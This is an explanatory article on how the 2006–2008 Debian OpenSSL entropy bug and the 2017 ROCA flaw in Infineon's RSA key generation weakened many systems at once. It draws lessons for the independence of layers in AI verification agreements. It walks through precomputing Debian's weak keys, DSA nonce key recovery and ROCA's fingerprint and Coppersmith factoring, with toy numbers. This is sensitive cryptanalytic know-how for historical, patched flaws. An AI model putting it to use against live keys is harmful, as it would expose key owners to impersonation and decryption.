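# Shared cryptographic flaws that break many security layers at once: the Debian OpenSSL bug, ROCA and AI verification

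## Keys, randomness and the independence of security checks

Digital security depends on secret numbers called keys. A laptop uses keys to protect its disk and to show which software it started. An identity card uses them to log its holder in to government services and to sign documents. Manufacturers often take the code that makes these keys from a cryptographic library, which is reusable code for making keys, signing and encrypting. The same library can be used in products that otherwise have little in common. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) states that the security of the internet depends on a small number of open-source libraries. When the Heartbleed bug in one of them, OpenSSL, became public in 2014, up to 66% of all websites were vulnerable.

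In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and elsewhere found that a library from the German chipmaker Infineon produced keys whose secret part an outsider could calculate. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, tested 41 laptop models that contained a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and reports what software the computer started. Ten of them produced the flawed keys. The same team looked up the keys of about 130,000 randomly chosen Estonian citizens and found that more than half were flawed. The Internet Society's *ROCA* (2017), a guide named after the flaw, put the number of affected Estonian identity cards at 750,000. The team also found the flaw in two Slovak identity cards. One supplier's code weakened both laptop disk encryption and Estonians' legal signatures, even though the two have different owners,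 rules and purposes.

The same thing could happen to the systems researchers have proposed for checking agreements about AI. They would rely on chips, logs and sensors that sign their data, and every signature needs a key that has to be generated somewhere.

### Key pairs, signatures and certificates

A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign or decrypt. Anyone may have the public key and use it to check the owner's signatures or encrypt messages to the owner. Computing the private key from the public key should be impossible in practice.

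RSA, the system involved in the 2017 case, gets this property from multiplication. Key generation turns random values into a private key and a public key. It begins by choosing two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplying them to get *N*. The public key is *N* and a second number, *e*. The private key is a number *d*, which is easy to calculate for someone who knows *p* and *q*. Someone who knows only the public key would first have to split *N* into its primes, and nobody has published a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer when *N* is long and the primes are well chosen. In 2017, the most common length for *N* was 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits.

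A small example shows the mechanism. If *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, then *N* = 33. With *e* = 3, *e* × *d* must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is 20. So *d* can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. To sign the number 4, the owner raises it to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the digital signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the signed number. If somebody changes the 4 to a 5 in transit, the check fails, because the signature still gives 4.

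Real documents are too long to sign as a single number, so the signer runs the document through a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a short value of fixed length (the hash), and signs the hash. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two documents with the same hash, so a signature on the hash covers the whole document. A signed log is a record of events whose entries or summaries are signed this way, so that later changes can be detected.

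This arithmetic doesn't establish who owns a key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's rules for digital signatures, gives the example of someone who makes a valid key pair, signs a message with it and claims to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement by an issuer that a public key belongs to a named person, server or device. The issuer signs with its own private key, so a certificate can be trusted only if that key is secure.

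### From noise to signature

A private key stays private only if nobody can guess the random values used to generate it. Entropy measures this unpredictability in bits, where *n* bits correspond to 2^*n* equally likely values. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely results, so they provide ten bits of entropy. When some values are more likely than others, cryptographers use a more cautious measure called min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely value. If a device produces the same 2,048-bit number half the time, its min-entropy is one bit, whatever it produces the other half.

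*Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a computer obtains unpredictable values, starting with an entropy source. Some sources are physical, such as thermal noise in a circuit. Others use system data or human activity, such as the clock or mouse movements, and their unpredictability is harder to quantify. The raw output may be biased. If a source provides at least five bits of entropy in every eight-bit output, for example, a generator that needs 128 bits of entropy has to collect 26 outputs. The collected bits form a short secret seed, which a software generator expands into a long output. Together, the source and the software form a random number generator, which supplies unpredictable values to the rest of the system.

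Key generation draws on that supply. A typical RSA routine takes a random number half as long as *N* and tests whether it is prime, trying others until it has two primes. The device then signs with the resulting private key, perhaps for years, and other people check its signatures with the public key.

Once the seed is chosen, key generation is a fixed calculation. The same seed, with the same software and settings, gives the same stream of numbers, the same primes and the same key, so there can't be more possible keys than seeds. A 15-bit seed has 2^15, or 32,768, possible values, so it can produce at most 32,768 different 2,048-bit keys. Hashing the seed, stretching it or choosing a longer key changes the keys, but not how many there are. If a million devices made their keys this way, each key would appear on about thirty of them.

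An attacker who knows the software can run key generation once for every seed, store the resulting key pairs, and then look up a victim's public key to find the matching private key. A faulty change in 2006 to the OpenSSL package in Debian, a version of Linux, made something close to this possible. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) reports that the full list took hours to days to generate.

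The ceiling also applies to systems that work correctly. In *Recommendation for Cryptographic Key Generation*, Barker, Roginsky and Davis (2020) give the example of a 128-bit key from a generator that supports only 112 bits of security, which limits the key to 112 bits of security too. That loss does no practical harm, since an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need more than a hundred million billion years to try all 2^112 values. With only 15 bits of security, the same attacker could try every value in less than a second.

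### Why the failure is silent

A weak key works normally, but someone can guess or calculate its secret part with a practical amount of computation. In the example above, anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11, work out that *d* is 7, and sign the number 4. The forged signature is 16, the same number the owner would produce, so no examination of the signature could reveal the forgery. Some signature systems add a random value each time, so even the owner's signatures on the same document differ, and a forger with the private key can follow the same procedure.

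The NIST standard requires anyone checking a signature to have assurance that the claimed signer owns the key pair, that the owner possesses the private key, and that the public key is arithmetically correct. A weak key can meet all three conditions even though someone else can also get the private key, and a successful check does not reveal this. Under the standard, a valid signature still means that "the key pair owner really signed the message", but that inference holds only while the private key is secret. The standard also warns that conforming to it does not make a particular implementation secure.

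When a server crashes or a card stops working, users complain. With a weak key, logins still succeed and documents still pass their checks, whether the owner or a forger is using the key. The consequences are worse when others rely on the signature as evidence. In attestation, for example, a device sends a signed report of its identity and the code it runs so that a remote party can decide whether to trust it. Nemec and colleagues point out that an attacker who recovers a TPM's attestation key can forge this report and run altered software without anyone noticing.

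### Three kinds of fault

Private keys can become recoverable in several ways, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

A key can be weak because too little randomness went into making it. The seed may have so few possible values that an attacker can try them all, or the generator may produce partly predictable numbers. Debian's bug was a flaw of this kind. *ROCA* (2017), the public summary by the Masaryk laboratory CRoCS, describes another, in which some Taiwanese citizen cards had faulty random number generators. The repair is to restore the entropy and then replace every key made while it was lacking.

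Even when enough randomness is available, key generation can produce numbers with a pattern that lets an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. ROCA was a fault of this kind. In a 512-bit key from Infineon's library, each 256-bit prime carried only 99 bits of entropy. That still leaves far too many possible values to list, but the attack exploited the pattern and did not need a list. A better source of randomness would not have helped. CRoCS stressed that the flaw "does NOT depend on a weak or a faulty random number generator" and that it affected every RSA key the vulnerable chips generated.

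**Secrets leaked while signing.** A key can be perfectly good on the day it is made and escape later through its own signatures. DSA and ECDSA, two signature systems that work differently from RSA, need a fresh nonce for each signature. A nonce is a number used once, and in these systems it must also be secret and unpredictable. Write *h* for the hash of the document, *d* for the private key and *k* for the nonce. The signature consists of two numbers: *r*, which depends on *k*, and

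*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*,

where all the arithmetic, including division, uses remainders with respect to a fixed public number. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to get the private key, *d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*. A signer who uses one nonce for two different documents gives *k* away. Because *r* is then the same in both signatures, subtracting one equation from the other removes *d* and leaves *k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂). The attacker needs only the two documents and their signatures. It follows that a key from a sound machine is not safe if its owner later signs with it on a machine whose random number generator is broken.

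Pornin wrote a procedure for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that avoids this dependence by calculating the nonce deterministically instead of drawing a new random number. The repair is easy to adopt because signatures made this way pass the existing checks, which don't require knowing how the signer got the nonce. For the same reason, a checker with a single signature cannot distinguish a carefully made nonce from a predictable one.

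### Layers that fail together

AI verification means checking whether states or companies keep to agreed rules on developing and using AI. The party being inspected is called the prover, and the party inspecting it is the verifier. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, lists what a verifier would want to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting systems can do. Rivals may refuse to sign an agreement if they cannot check on each other, so the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* treats verifiability as a condition that can determine whether an agreement is politically feasible.

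Any one verification method might fail or be defeated by a determined cheat, so designers use several layers. Each layer is a set of checks that should establish compliance without relying on the other layers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers, ranging from security features inside AI chips to interviews with staff.

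A component on which two or more layers rely is a shared dependency. When one cause makes several layers fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure, or common-mode failure. The term is standard in nuclear safety, where the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines such events as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Engineers there look for both the cause and the similarity that exposes several components to it, such as a common design or maintenance crew. In the Infineon case, the cause was a bad method of choosing primes, and the similarity was the library, which had been in use since at least 2012.

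Suppose each of two layers misses 1 violation in 100. If they fail independently, both miss 1 in 10,000. Now suppose both get their keys from the same library, and the library has a 1 in 200 chance of containing a flaw that lets the prover forge the evidence in both layers. The chance that both miss a violation is then at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times the independent rate. Adding a third layer with keys from the same library would not bring it below 1 in 200.

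Forgery can also be harder to notice than the failures reliability engineers usually worry about. Two broken sensors will often disagree, which warns the verifier that something is wrong. But a prover who holds both sensors' private keys can forge matching reports, which would ordinarily make the verifier more confident. Staff interviews do not depend on signatures in this way, but a whistleblower's report might if it travels over an encrypted channel whose keys came from the same library.

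## How the Debian OpenSSL bug made keys guessable

Debian is the basis of Ubuntu and many smaller operating systems. Its maintainers adapt other people's programs and distribute them as packages. From September 2006 until Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008, its OpenSSL package generated keys with almost no randomness because a maintainer had removed a line of code to silence a warning. Remote logins, web servers, private networks and the Tor anonymity network all used keys from that package.

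### The line Debian removed

OpenSSL's software generator keeps an entropy pool, a block of internal data into which it mixes the values it receives. Two functions work on the pool. `RAND_add` puts data in: a program passes it a buffer (a stretch of memory) that might hold 32 random bytes from the operating system, and the function hashes those bytes into the pool. `RAND_bytes` draws random numbers out. In 2006 both functions contained the same instruction:

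`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

The call adds *j* bytes from the buffer `buf` to a running hash, `m`. In `RAND_add`, this carried the seed into the pool. In `RAND_bytes`, it played a minor role, mixing in whatever old data was in the buffer a program had supplied to receive random numbers. Edge (2008) explained in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that removing the call from `RAND_bytes` might lose a little entropy, while removing it from `RAND_add` stops any entropy from getting in.

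Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, warns when a program uses memory that hasn't been filled yet, which is usually a mistake. The OpenSSL developers did this deliberately, since leftover data could do no harm and might add some unpredictability. Anyone who ran Valgrind on a program that used OpenSSL therefore got a stream of warnings. Because of this, the call in `RAND_bytes` could be turned off with a compile-time setting called PURIFY, named after a similar tool, but the call in `RAND_add` had no such setting.

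Richard Kettlewell reported the warnings to Debian on 19 April 2006. Cox (2008) writes in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* that the report included a correct fix. But the Debian maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, saw that warnings also came from other places and concluded that the fault must lie in `RAND_add`. On 1 May, Roeckx asked the openssl-dev mailing list about removing both calls and wrote, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). Ulf Möller, writing from an OpenSSL address, replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Someone outside the OpenSSL team, who had compiled OpenSSL with the PURIFY setting and got no more warnings, also seemed to approve of the removal.

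Roeckx removed both calls. Debian's bug tracker entry, *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006), marks the problem as fixed in version 0.9.8b-1 on 14 May. Weimer's (2008) security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, lists a later version, 0.9.8c-1, as the first vulnerable one and dates its upload to 17 September.

### What still entered the pool

Yilek and colleagues found that after the change, `RAND_add` still mixed the length of each buffer into the pool, but not the contents. If a program supplied 32 random bytes, the pool received only the number 32. `RAND_bytes` still mixed in the number of bytes the program had requested and its process ID, a number the operating system assigns to each running program.

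OpenSSL included the process number as a precaution because when a program splits into two running copies, both start with identical pools. Without something to tell them apart, they would draw identical "random" numbers. This problem continued after the Debian bug. OpenSSL 1.1.1 had a rewritten generator with protection against such splits, but Debian's *CVE-2019-1549* records that programs did not use the protection by default until version 1.1.1d.

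On an affected machine, the pool began as all zeros. The buffer lengths and the order of the calls depended mostly on the program, so anyone with a copy of it could work them out. The search for primes added no uncertainty, because an attacker could reproduce it. Only the process number varied from one run to the next, and Linux had just 32,768 possible process numbers by default.

OpenSSL checked for too little entropy by keeping a running estimate of how much the pool had received, and `RAND_bytes` returned an error if the estimate was too low. But as Cox pointed out, the altered `RAND_add` still raised the estimate as though the data had been mixed in, so programs got their random numbers without an error.

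### Who was at fault

Ben Laurie, a member of the OpenSSL core team, blamed Debian. In *The perils of security tools* (2008), he argued that Debian should have sent its change to the OpenSSL developers, who would have laughed at it and explained why it was a terrible idea. His maxim was "never fix a bug you don't understand". Roeckx's message supports this view, since he admitted in it that he did not know what the change would do. He also did not mention that Debian planned to ship the result to all its users. *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008) suggests that Möller may have had in mind only a special build for debugging. Cox had read the replies as permission to go ahead, but conceded, after a reader objected, that they could have referred only to a debugging build.

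On the other reading, Roeckx asked the right people and got a bad answer. Edge's companion article, *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (2008), notes that OpenSSL's website described openssl-dev as the list for discussing the library's development. The address that Laurie said Debian should have used appeared nowhere in OpenSSL's documentation. About a year after the first exchange, someone told the list that Debian had commented out the lines, and nobody responded. The code's only explanation for the PURIFY switch was the comment "purify complains". Eric Young, who wrote that code before the OpenSSL project took it over, accepted some of the blame, admitting to "not being clear enough" about why the warning didn't matter (Young 2008, also in *The perils of security tools*).

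Laurie and Cox both thought that an OpenSSL developer who saw the actual patch would probably have caught the mistake. Tim Hudson's experience makes that less certain. He had handled vulnerability reports for RSA Security's developer kits, and he read the patch after the announcement, knowing that it contained a serious error. Yet he missed the context on first reading, as he admitted in *The actual change* (Hudson, 2008). A patch shows little of the code around the altered lines, and here the harmful deletion looked the same as the harmless one. A reviewer would have had to open the whole file to see which function each line belonged to.

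The PURIFY setting would have been safer, because it removed only the harmless call. Debian eventually restored the call in `RAND_add` and left the one in `RAND_bytes` disabled. By 2010 the OpenSSL source had a comment explaining that the leftover data could trigger warnings.

### Counting the possible keys

To recognise weak keys on web servers, Yilek and colleagues had to generate all of them. They started with the 32,768 process numbers.

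The keys also depended on the type of computer, because OpenSSL mixed numbers into the pool as they were stored in memory. Their stored form varies with the processor's byte order and with whether it works in 32-bit or 64-bit units. The three combinations that mattered were 32-bit machines with either byte order and 64-bit machines that store the lowest byte first.

The last factor was a file called `.rnd` in the user's home directory, which OpenSSL's command-line tools used to carry randomness over from one run to the next. With the bug, the file's contents had no effect, so every 1,024-byte file led to the same key. Whether the file existed still mattered, because reading it meant an extra call to `RAND_add`, which added another length to the pool. Older and newer versions of OpenSSL behaved differently when the file was missing, so there were three conditions: file present, file missing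 with an older version, and file missing with a newer one.

32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 keys for each key size

This is about 2^18.2, so a key had at most 18.2 bits of entropy, whether it was 512 or 8,192 bits long. An attacker who knew the type of machine and the state of the `.rnd` file had only 15 bits to guess.

Other counts from the time are lower. The Debian Wiki gives 32,767 possible streams of random numbers for each type of machine, or 98,301 in all. It leaves out process number 0, which belongs to the core of the operating system, and does not multiply by the three `.rnd` conditions. Cox's figure of 32,767 SSH keys of a given type and size is for one type of machine. Even the list of 294,912 was incomplete. Yilek and colleagues warned that people who had used unusual options or a different program would have other keys. A search of the standard list would miss those keys, although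 they came from the same broken generator.

### One list for every machine

The private key depended only on the kind of machine, key generator, settings and process number, so two people who shared all of these got the same key. An attacker could therefore make one list of keys in advance and use it against every target.

The security researcher H D Moore did this for SSH, the standard system for logging in to remote machines, and described the method in an explanation that g0tmi1k has reposted as *Debian OpenSSL Predictable PRNG*. Moore copied the programs from a vulnerable Ubuntu system and wrote a small piece of code that intercepted each request for the process number and returned a number Moore chose. A script then ran the key generator with each process number from 1 to 32,767.

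Moore generated all the 1,024-bit DSA and 2,048-bit RSA keys for ordinary PCs in two hours on 31 processor cores. The 4,096-bit RSA keys took about six hours, and Moore estimated 100 hours for the 8,192-bit ones. Longer keys took more time, but only one person had to make the lists. By 15 May, two days after Debian's announcement, readers commenting on Edge's article were linking to them.

Each file name in the lists contained a fingerprint, a short hash of the public key. An attacker who had a victim's public key could compute its fingerprint, find the matching file and read the private key. Without the public key, the attacker could still try to log in with every key in the lists. Moore estimated that this would take a couple of hours for the two common key types, unless the server blocked repeated attempts. Process numbers count upwards from when a computer starts, so Moore advised trying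 numbers below 200 first for keys that a server had made while booting.

### Good keys used on affected machines

In the advisory, Weimer also told users to treat every DSA key as compromised if anyone had ever used it on an affected system to sign or log in, even if the key was generated elsewhere. The bug made the nonces used in DSA signatures guessable, and anyone who learns the nonce behind a signature can calculate the private key.

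As shown earlier, the private key is *d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*, where *h* is the hash, *k* is the nonce, and *r* and *s* make up the signature. The arithmetic is mod *q*, which means keeping only the remainder after division by a public number *q*. For example, if *q* = 11, *r* = 5, *k* = 3, *h* = 2 and *s* = 5, then *s* × *k* − *h* = 15 − 2 = 13, which is 2 mod 11. Dividing by 5 here means multiplying by 9, because 5 × 9 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The private key is therefore 2 × 9 = 18, which is 7 mod 11.

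An attacker can find *k* by guessing and checking each guess against the *r* in the signature. DSA calculates *r* as (*g*^*k* mod *p*) mod *q*, where *p* and *g* are also public. If *p* = 23 and *g* = 9, then *k* = 1 gives *r* = 9, and *k* = 2 gives *r* = 1. For *k* = 3, 9³ is 729, which is 16 mod 23, and 16 mod 11 is 5. That matches the *r* in the signature, so the nonce was 3. A 1,024-bit DSA key of that period normally had a 160-bit *q*, which made trying every possible nonce hopeless. On an affected machine, the attacker only had to try the nonces that the broken generator could produce, and there were few of these for a program that started, signed once and stopped.

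A single SSH login with a DSA key could be enough to expose the key. During the login, the user's computer signs data to prove that it holds the private key. If that computer ran the faulty package, anyone who obtained the signature and the signed data might be able to calculate the key. Installing the corrected package later did not fix signatures that had already been made. Unlike DSA signatures, RSA signatures in SSH do not need a secret nonce, so a good RSA key did not leak this way.

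Attackers and researchers have exploited the same weakness elsewhere. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) reports that a 2012 study recovered the private DSA keys of 1% of SSH hosts because their nonces had repeated. In 2013, thieves stole dozens to hundreds of bitcoins from Android wallets whose ECDSA signatures had a similar flaw.

### What fell together

The Debian Wiki kept a list of the programs that needed new keys, and of some that did not.

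| Use | Affected | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | OpenSSH server and user keys, Dropbear | |
| Web and mail servers | Certificate keys made with OpenSSL, including those for Apache, Postfix, Exim and Dovecot | Keys made with GnuTLS |
| Private networks (VPNs) | OpenVPN, strongSwan, tinc | Openswan's own RSA keys |
| Central login (Kerberos) | Heimdal | MIT Kerberos |
| Encrypted storage | encfs | cryptsetup |
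| Signed and encrypted messages | DKIM keys for signing mail | GnuPG |
| Domain names | DNSSEC keys | |
| Managing many servers | Puppet, Cfengine | |
| Anonymous browsing | Tor | |
| Password storage | pwsafe | |

Heimdal and MIT Kerberos implement the same protocol, but Heimdal took its cryptography from OpenSSL while MIT Kerberos had its own. An organisation's choice between them, perhaps made years earlier for unrelated reasons, therefore decided whether its random keys were safe. The bug also weakened passwords, because the password manager pwsafe suggested predictable ones during the affected period. As a result, people had guessable passwords on websites that had never used Debian.

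Weak keys also spread to servers that did not have the bug, including those running other operating systems. SSH users normally generate a key pair on their own computer and copy the public key to each server they want to reach. A server with a sound copy of OpenSSL could therefore still admit anyone who had found the matching private key on Moore's lists. Updating OpenSSL on the server did not fix this, so its administrator had to find and remove the weak public keys. Edge reported that the Debian project suspended public-key logins on its own machines and reset every password, because an attacker could have decrypted earlier SSH sessions and read the passwords in them.

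Certificates moved between machines in the same way. An organisation might generate a web server's key on an affected Ubuntu laptop and install it on a server that ran something else, where the key would still be weak. If the weak key belonged to a certificate issuer, the damage spread further. According to the Debian Wiki, anyone who had made the issuing key for an OpenVPN network with the faulty package had to create a new issuer.

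### What survived

Some encrypted connections were secure even when one end had a broken generator. Browsers and web servers at the time mainly used two methods to agree on a secret for each connection. In one, the browser chose the secret and encrypted it with the server's public RSA key. In the other, called Diffie–Hellman, each side contributed a fresh secret number, and the server used its long-term private key only to sign its contribution.

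With the RSA method, the server did not need to generate anything secret during the connection. Yilek and colleagues point out that if the server's RSA key was good and the browser ran on an unaffected system, the connection was secure, however bad the server's random numbers were. Most browsers were unaffected, because Internet Explorer and Firefox did not use OpenSSL. But if the server's RSA key was weak, an eavesdropper could recover the connection's secret and read everything, including traffic recorded earlier.

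When a connection used Diffie–Hellman, an attacker with the server's weak private key could impersonate the server, but could read a recorded connection only if at least one side's temporary number was predictable. Of the 746 servers that had weak keys on the first day of the team's survey, 357 chose Diffie–Hellman when the test program connected. Many of their visitors got no benefit, because the browsers that would also choose Diffie–Hellman had only about a fifth of the market.

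Busy servers were also harder to attack than one would expect from the small number of process numbers. The Apache web server ran several long-lived processes, and each connection changed the pool of the process that handled it. An attacker who arrived late could not tell how many connections, or what kinds, a process had handled. Yilek and colleagues built a working attack on Apache's Diffie–Hellman connections, but the attacker had to record all traffic from the moment the server started.

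The bug also weakened Tor, which hides who is talking to whom by passing traffic through three relays, each of which removes one layer of encryption. *The Debian OpenSSL flaw* (arma, 2008), a post on the Tor Project's blog, estimated that 300 of the 1,500 to 2,000 relays had weak keys. An eavesdropper could fully decrypt the traffic only if all three relays were weak. If users had picked relays evenly at random, between about 1 in 300 and 1 in 125 routes would have been fully exposed. Users who ran Tor on Debian were worse off, because an eavesdropper near them could remove all the encryption their own computers had added.

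Tor users also rely on a signed list of relays. For Tor's newer development versions, six servers called directory authorities vote on the list, and users' software accepts it only if at least four of them have signed it. This is meant to protect users even if an attacker controls three authorities. But three authorities had generated their keys with the faulty Debian package, according to the Tor Project's *Tor 0.2.0.26-rc is out* (2008). An attacker who worked out those three keys needed only one more to forge the list and send chosen users into a network made up entirely of the attacker's own relays. Users were at risk even if they had never used Debian, and the Tor Project's *Tor security advisory* (2008) told everyone running the development versions to upgrade.

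## How ROCA exposed RSA private keys

The chips that ran Infineon's library had working random number generators, unlike computers with Debian's faulty package. The weakness was in how the library built *p* and *q*, the two secret primes whose product is the public number *N* in an RSA key.

Anyone who finds either prime can work out the private key. When both are random, *N* contains no useful hint about them, but Infineon's primes followed a formula that left traces in *N*.

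### How the library built its primes

The library's code stays inside the chip, so Nemec and colleagues never saw it. They exported large numbers of keys from Infineon cards and worked out from the statistics that every prime had the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

The random parts are *k* and *a*. *M* is the same for every key of a given length, and anyone can calculate it by multiplying consecutive primes, starting from 2. For a 2,048-bit key, *M* is the product of the 126 primes up to 701.

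This formula helps a slow chip because finding primes by testing random numbers takes time. A 2,048-bit key needs primes of 1,024 bits, and only about 1 in 710 numbers of that size is prime. Each test is a long calculation, and most candidates fail because they are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or another small prime.

Infineon's formula never produces a candidate divisible by a prime up to 701. Each of those primes divides *k* × *M*. Because 65537 is a larger prime, none of them divides a power of 65537 or the remainder when that power is divided by *M*, so none can divide the sum of *k* × *M* and the remainder. About 1 in 60 of the remaining candidates is prime, so the chip has to run only about a twelfth as many tests.

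Joye and Paillier had published a safe version of this shortcut in 2006, which Nemec, Sýs and colleagues compare with Infineon's formula in *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*. The 2006 method starts from a random number that shares no factor with *M*. If the resulting candidate isn't prime, the chip multiplies the number by a constant and tries again. Because the starting point is random, dividing *p* by *M* can leave any remainder that shares no factor with *M*. Infineon used a fixed starting point, 65537, so the only possible remainders were powers of 65537 modulo *M*.

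In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) remarked that such a choice could even be a deliberate weakness that would look like a mistake. Petr Švenda, one of the researchers who found the flaw, thought it was more likely an accident. He told Linux Weekly News that the pattern was too obvious for a planned backdoor (*ROCA: Return Of the Coppersmith Attack*).

The formula greatly reduced the randomness in each prime. The approximate figures below follow from the sizes that Nemec and colleagues published.

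| Key length (bits) | Length of each prime | Largest prime in *M* | Length of *M* | Random bits in *k* | Random bits in *a* | Total random bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 167 | 219 | 37 | 62 | 99 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 353 | 475 | 37 | 135 | 172 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 701 | 971 | 53 | 256 | 309 |
| 3,072 | 1,536 | 701 | 971 | 565 | 256 | 821 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,427 | 1,962 | 86 | 435 | 521 |

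Nobody could list all 2^309 possible primes, so the attack that worked on Debian's keys would have failed. The keys were vulnerable because *M* is almost as long as the prime itself in a 2,048-bit key, which means an attacker who guesses *a* correctly knows most of *p*.

### The fingerprint

The pattern in the primes carries over to *N*. Write the second prime as *q* = *l* × *M* + (65537^*b* mod *M*) and multiply the two together. Every term in the product contains *M* except the last one, which comes from the two powers of 65537. Dividing by *M* removes all the other terms and leaves

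*N* mod *M* = 65537^(*a* + *b*) mod *M*

So *N* must also leave a power of 65537 as its remainder, and anyone can check this from the public key.

A small *M*, such as 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, shows how the check works. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, and the successive powers of 17 leave 17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173 and 1 before repeating, so the *N* of a key from Infineon's library can leave only these 12 remainders. The *N* of an ordinary RSA key can leave any of the 48 remainders that are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. If *N* leaves 11, for example, the key can't have come from Infineon's library, because 11 is not among the 12.

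A toy key built by Infineon's method could use the primes *p* = 2 × 210 + 79 = 499 and *q* = 1 × 210 + 47 = 257. Their product, *N* = 128,243, leaves a remainder of 143 when divided by 210. This remainder must be on the list because 79 is the second power and 47 is the fifth, and multiplying them gives the seventh, which is 143.

An ordinary key would pass this small test by luck with probability 12/48, or 1/4. Including the prime 11 in *M* raises the number of ordinary remainders to 480, but still only 12 are powers of 65537, so the probability falls to 1/40. With 13 as well, it is 1/480. The number of powers grows more slowly because the powers repeat in a cycle modulo each prime, and the cycle lengths share factors. The cycle has four steps modulo 5 and six modulo 7, so the two repeat together every 12 steps instead of every 24. With all 39 primes that the library used for 512-bit keys,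 about 2^62 of the 2^216 possible remainders are powers of 65537. An ordinary key then passes with probability 2^−154, which will never happen in practice.

Checking whether one number is a power of another in this kind of arithmetic usually means solving a discrete logarithm problem, which is hard. Here it takes microseconds, because a computer can work through the small primes in *M* separately. The same test works for every key length, since the *M* for 512-bit keys divides every larger *M*. Nemec and colleagues found that the test detected all 3 million keys they tried from Infineon's library and gave no false alarms on a million OpenSSL keys.

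The fingerprint shows only where a key came from. It reveals the sum *a* + *b*, but neither *a* nor *b*. As CRoCS warned, an attacker can still use it to find the vulnerable keys in a large collection before spending money on factoring.

### Coppersmith's method

In 1996, Don Coppersmith showed that someone who knows half the bits of *p* can quickly calculate the rest. *On Factoring and Power Divisor Problems via Rank-3 Lattices* (2025) calls this result "factoring with a hint". The hint can be the remainder *r* from dividing *p* by *M*, instead of consecutive digits of *p*. Knowing *r* is as useful as knowing as many bits of *p* as *M* has. An attacker who has guessed *a* knows *r* and only has to find *k*.

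The method begins with the expression *f*(*x*) = *M* × *x* + *r*. When *x* is the true *k*, its value is *p*. The attacker doesn't know *p*, but does know that *f*(*k*) and *N* are both multiples of it. Multiplying such expressions and adding them together gives new ones that are also multiples of *p* when *x* = *k*. The attacker looks for a combination *g*(*x*) with coefficients so small that *g*(*k*) has to be smaller than *p*. Zero is the only multiple of *p* that small:

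if *p* divides *g*(*k*) and |*g*(*k*)| < *p*, then *g*(*k*) = 0

This is an ordinary equation in one unknown, and a computer can solve it by standard methods.

For the toy key, suppose the attacker guesses that *r* = 79, so *f*(*x*) = 210*x* + 79. One useful combination is

5 × *f*(*x*)² − 1,210 × *f*(*x*) − 5 × *N* = 44,100 × (5*x*² − 2*x* − 16)

When *x* = *k*, every term on the left is a multiple of *p*. Since 44,100 is 210² and shares no factor with *p*, the expression in brackets must also be a multiple of *p*. If *k* is a whole number from 0 to 7, that expression lies between −16 and 215. If *p* is the larger of the two primes, it exceeds the square root of *N*, which is about 358, so the expression must be zero. The equation 5*x*² − 2*x* − 16 = 0 has the solutions 2 and −1.6. Since *k* is a whole number, *k* = 2, so *p* = 2 × 210 + 79 = 499, and dividing *N* by 499 gives 257.

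With real keys, the difficult step is finding a combination with small enough coefficients. Attackers use lattice reduction, which combines a set of vectors (here, lists of coefficients) into shorter ones. This takes nearly all the computing time. If the guess for *a* is wrong, the attacker finds no factor and tries the next guess.

### Fewer guesses

A 2,048-bit key has about 2^256 possible values of *a*, far too many to try. Finding either prime is enough, but that only halves the work. Nemec and colleagues reduced the number of values to try by using less information about *p*.

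Coppersmith's method needs a hint a quarter as long as *N*, which is 512 bits for a 2,048-bit key. *M* supplies 971 bits, so the attacker can remove some of its small primes and work with the smaller product, *M*′. Because *M*′ divides *M*, *p* still has the same remainder as a power of 65537 when divided by *M*′. The remainders of those powers repeat sooner with *M*′ than with *M*, so the attacker has fewer to guess.

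In the toy example, removing 7 from 210 leaves *M*′ = 30. Powers of 65537 now leave only the remainders 17, 19, 23 and 1, so the attacker has four guesses to try instead of 12. But *p* is now 16 × 30 + 19, so the unknown multiplier has grown from 2 to 16 and each guess takes more work.

Some primes are much better to remove than others. The *M* for 512-bit keys includes 167, the only prime in *M* whose cycle length is divisible by 83. Removing it shortens *M* by just 7.4 of its 219 bits but divides the number of guesses by 83. The team's program repeatedly made the removal that reduced the guesses most relative to the bits lost, then searched for better combinations nearby. This second search at most halved the total time.

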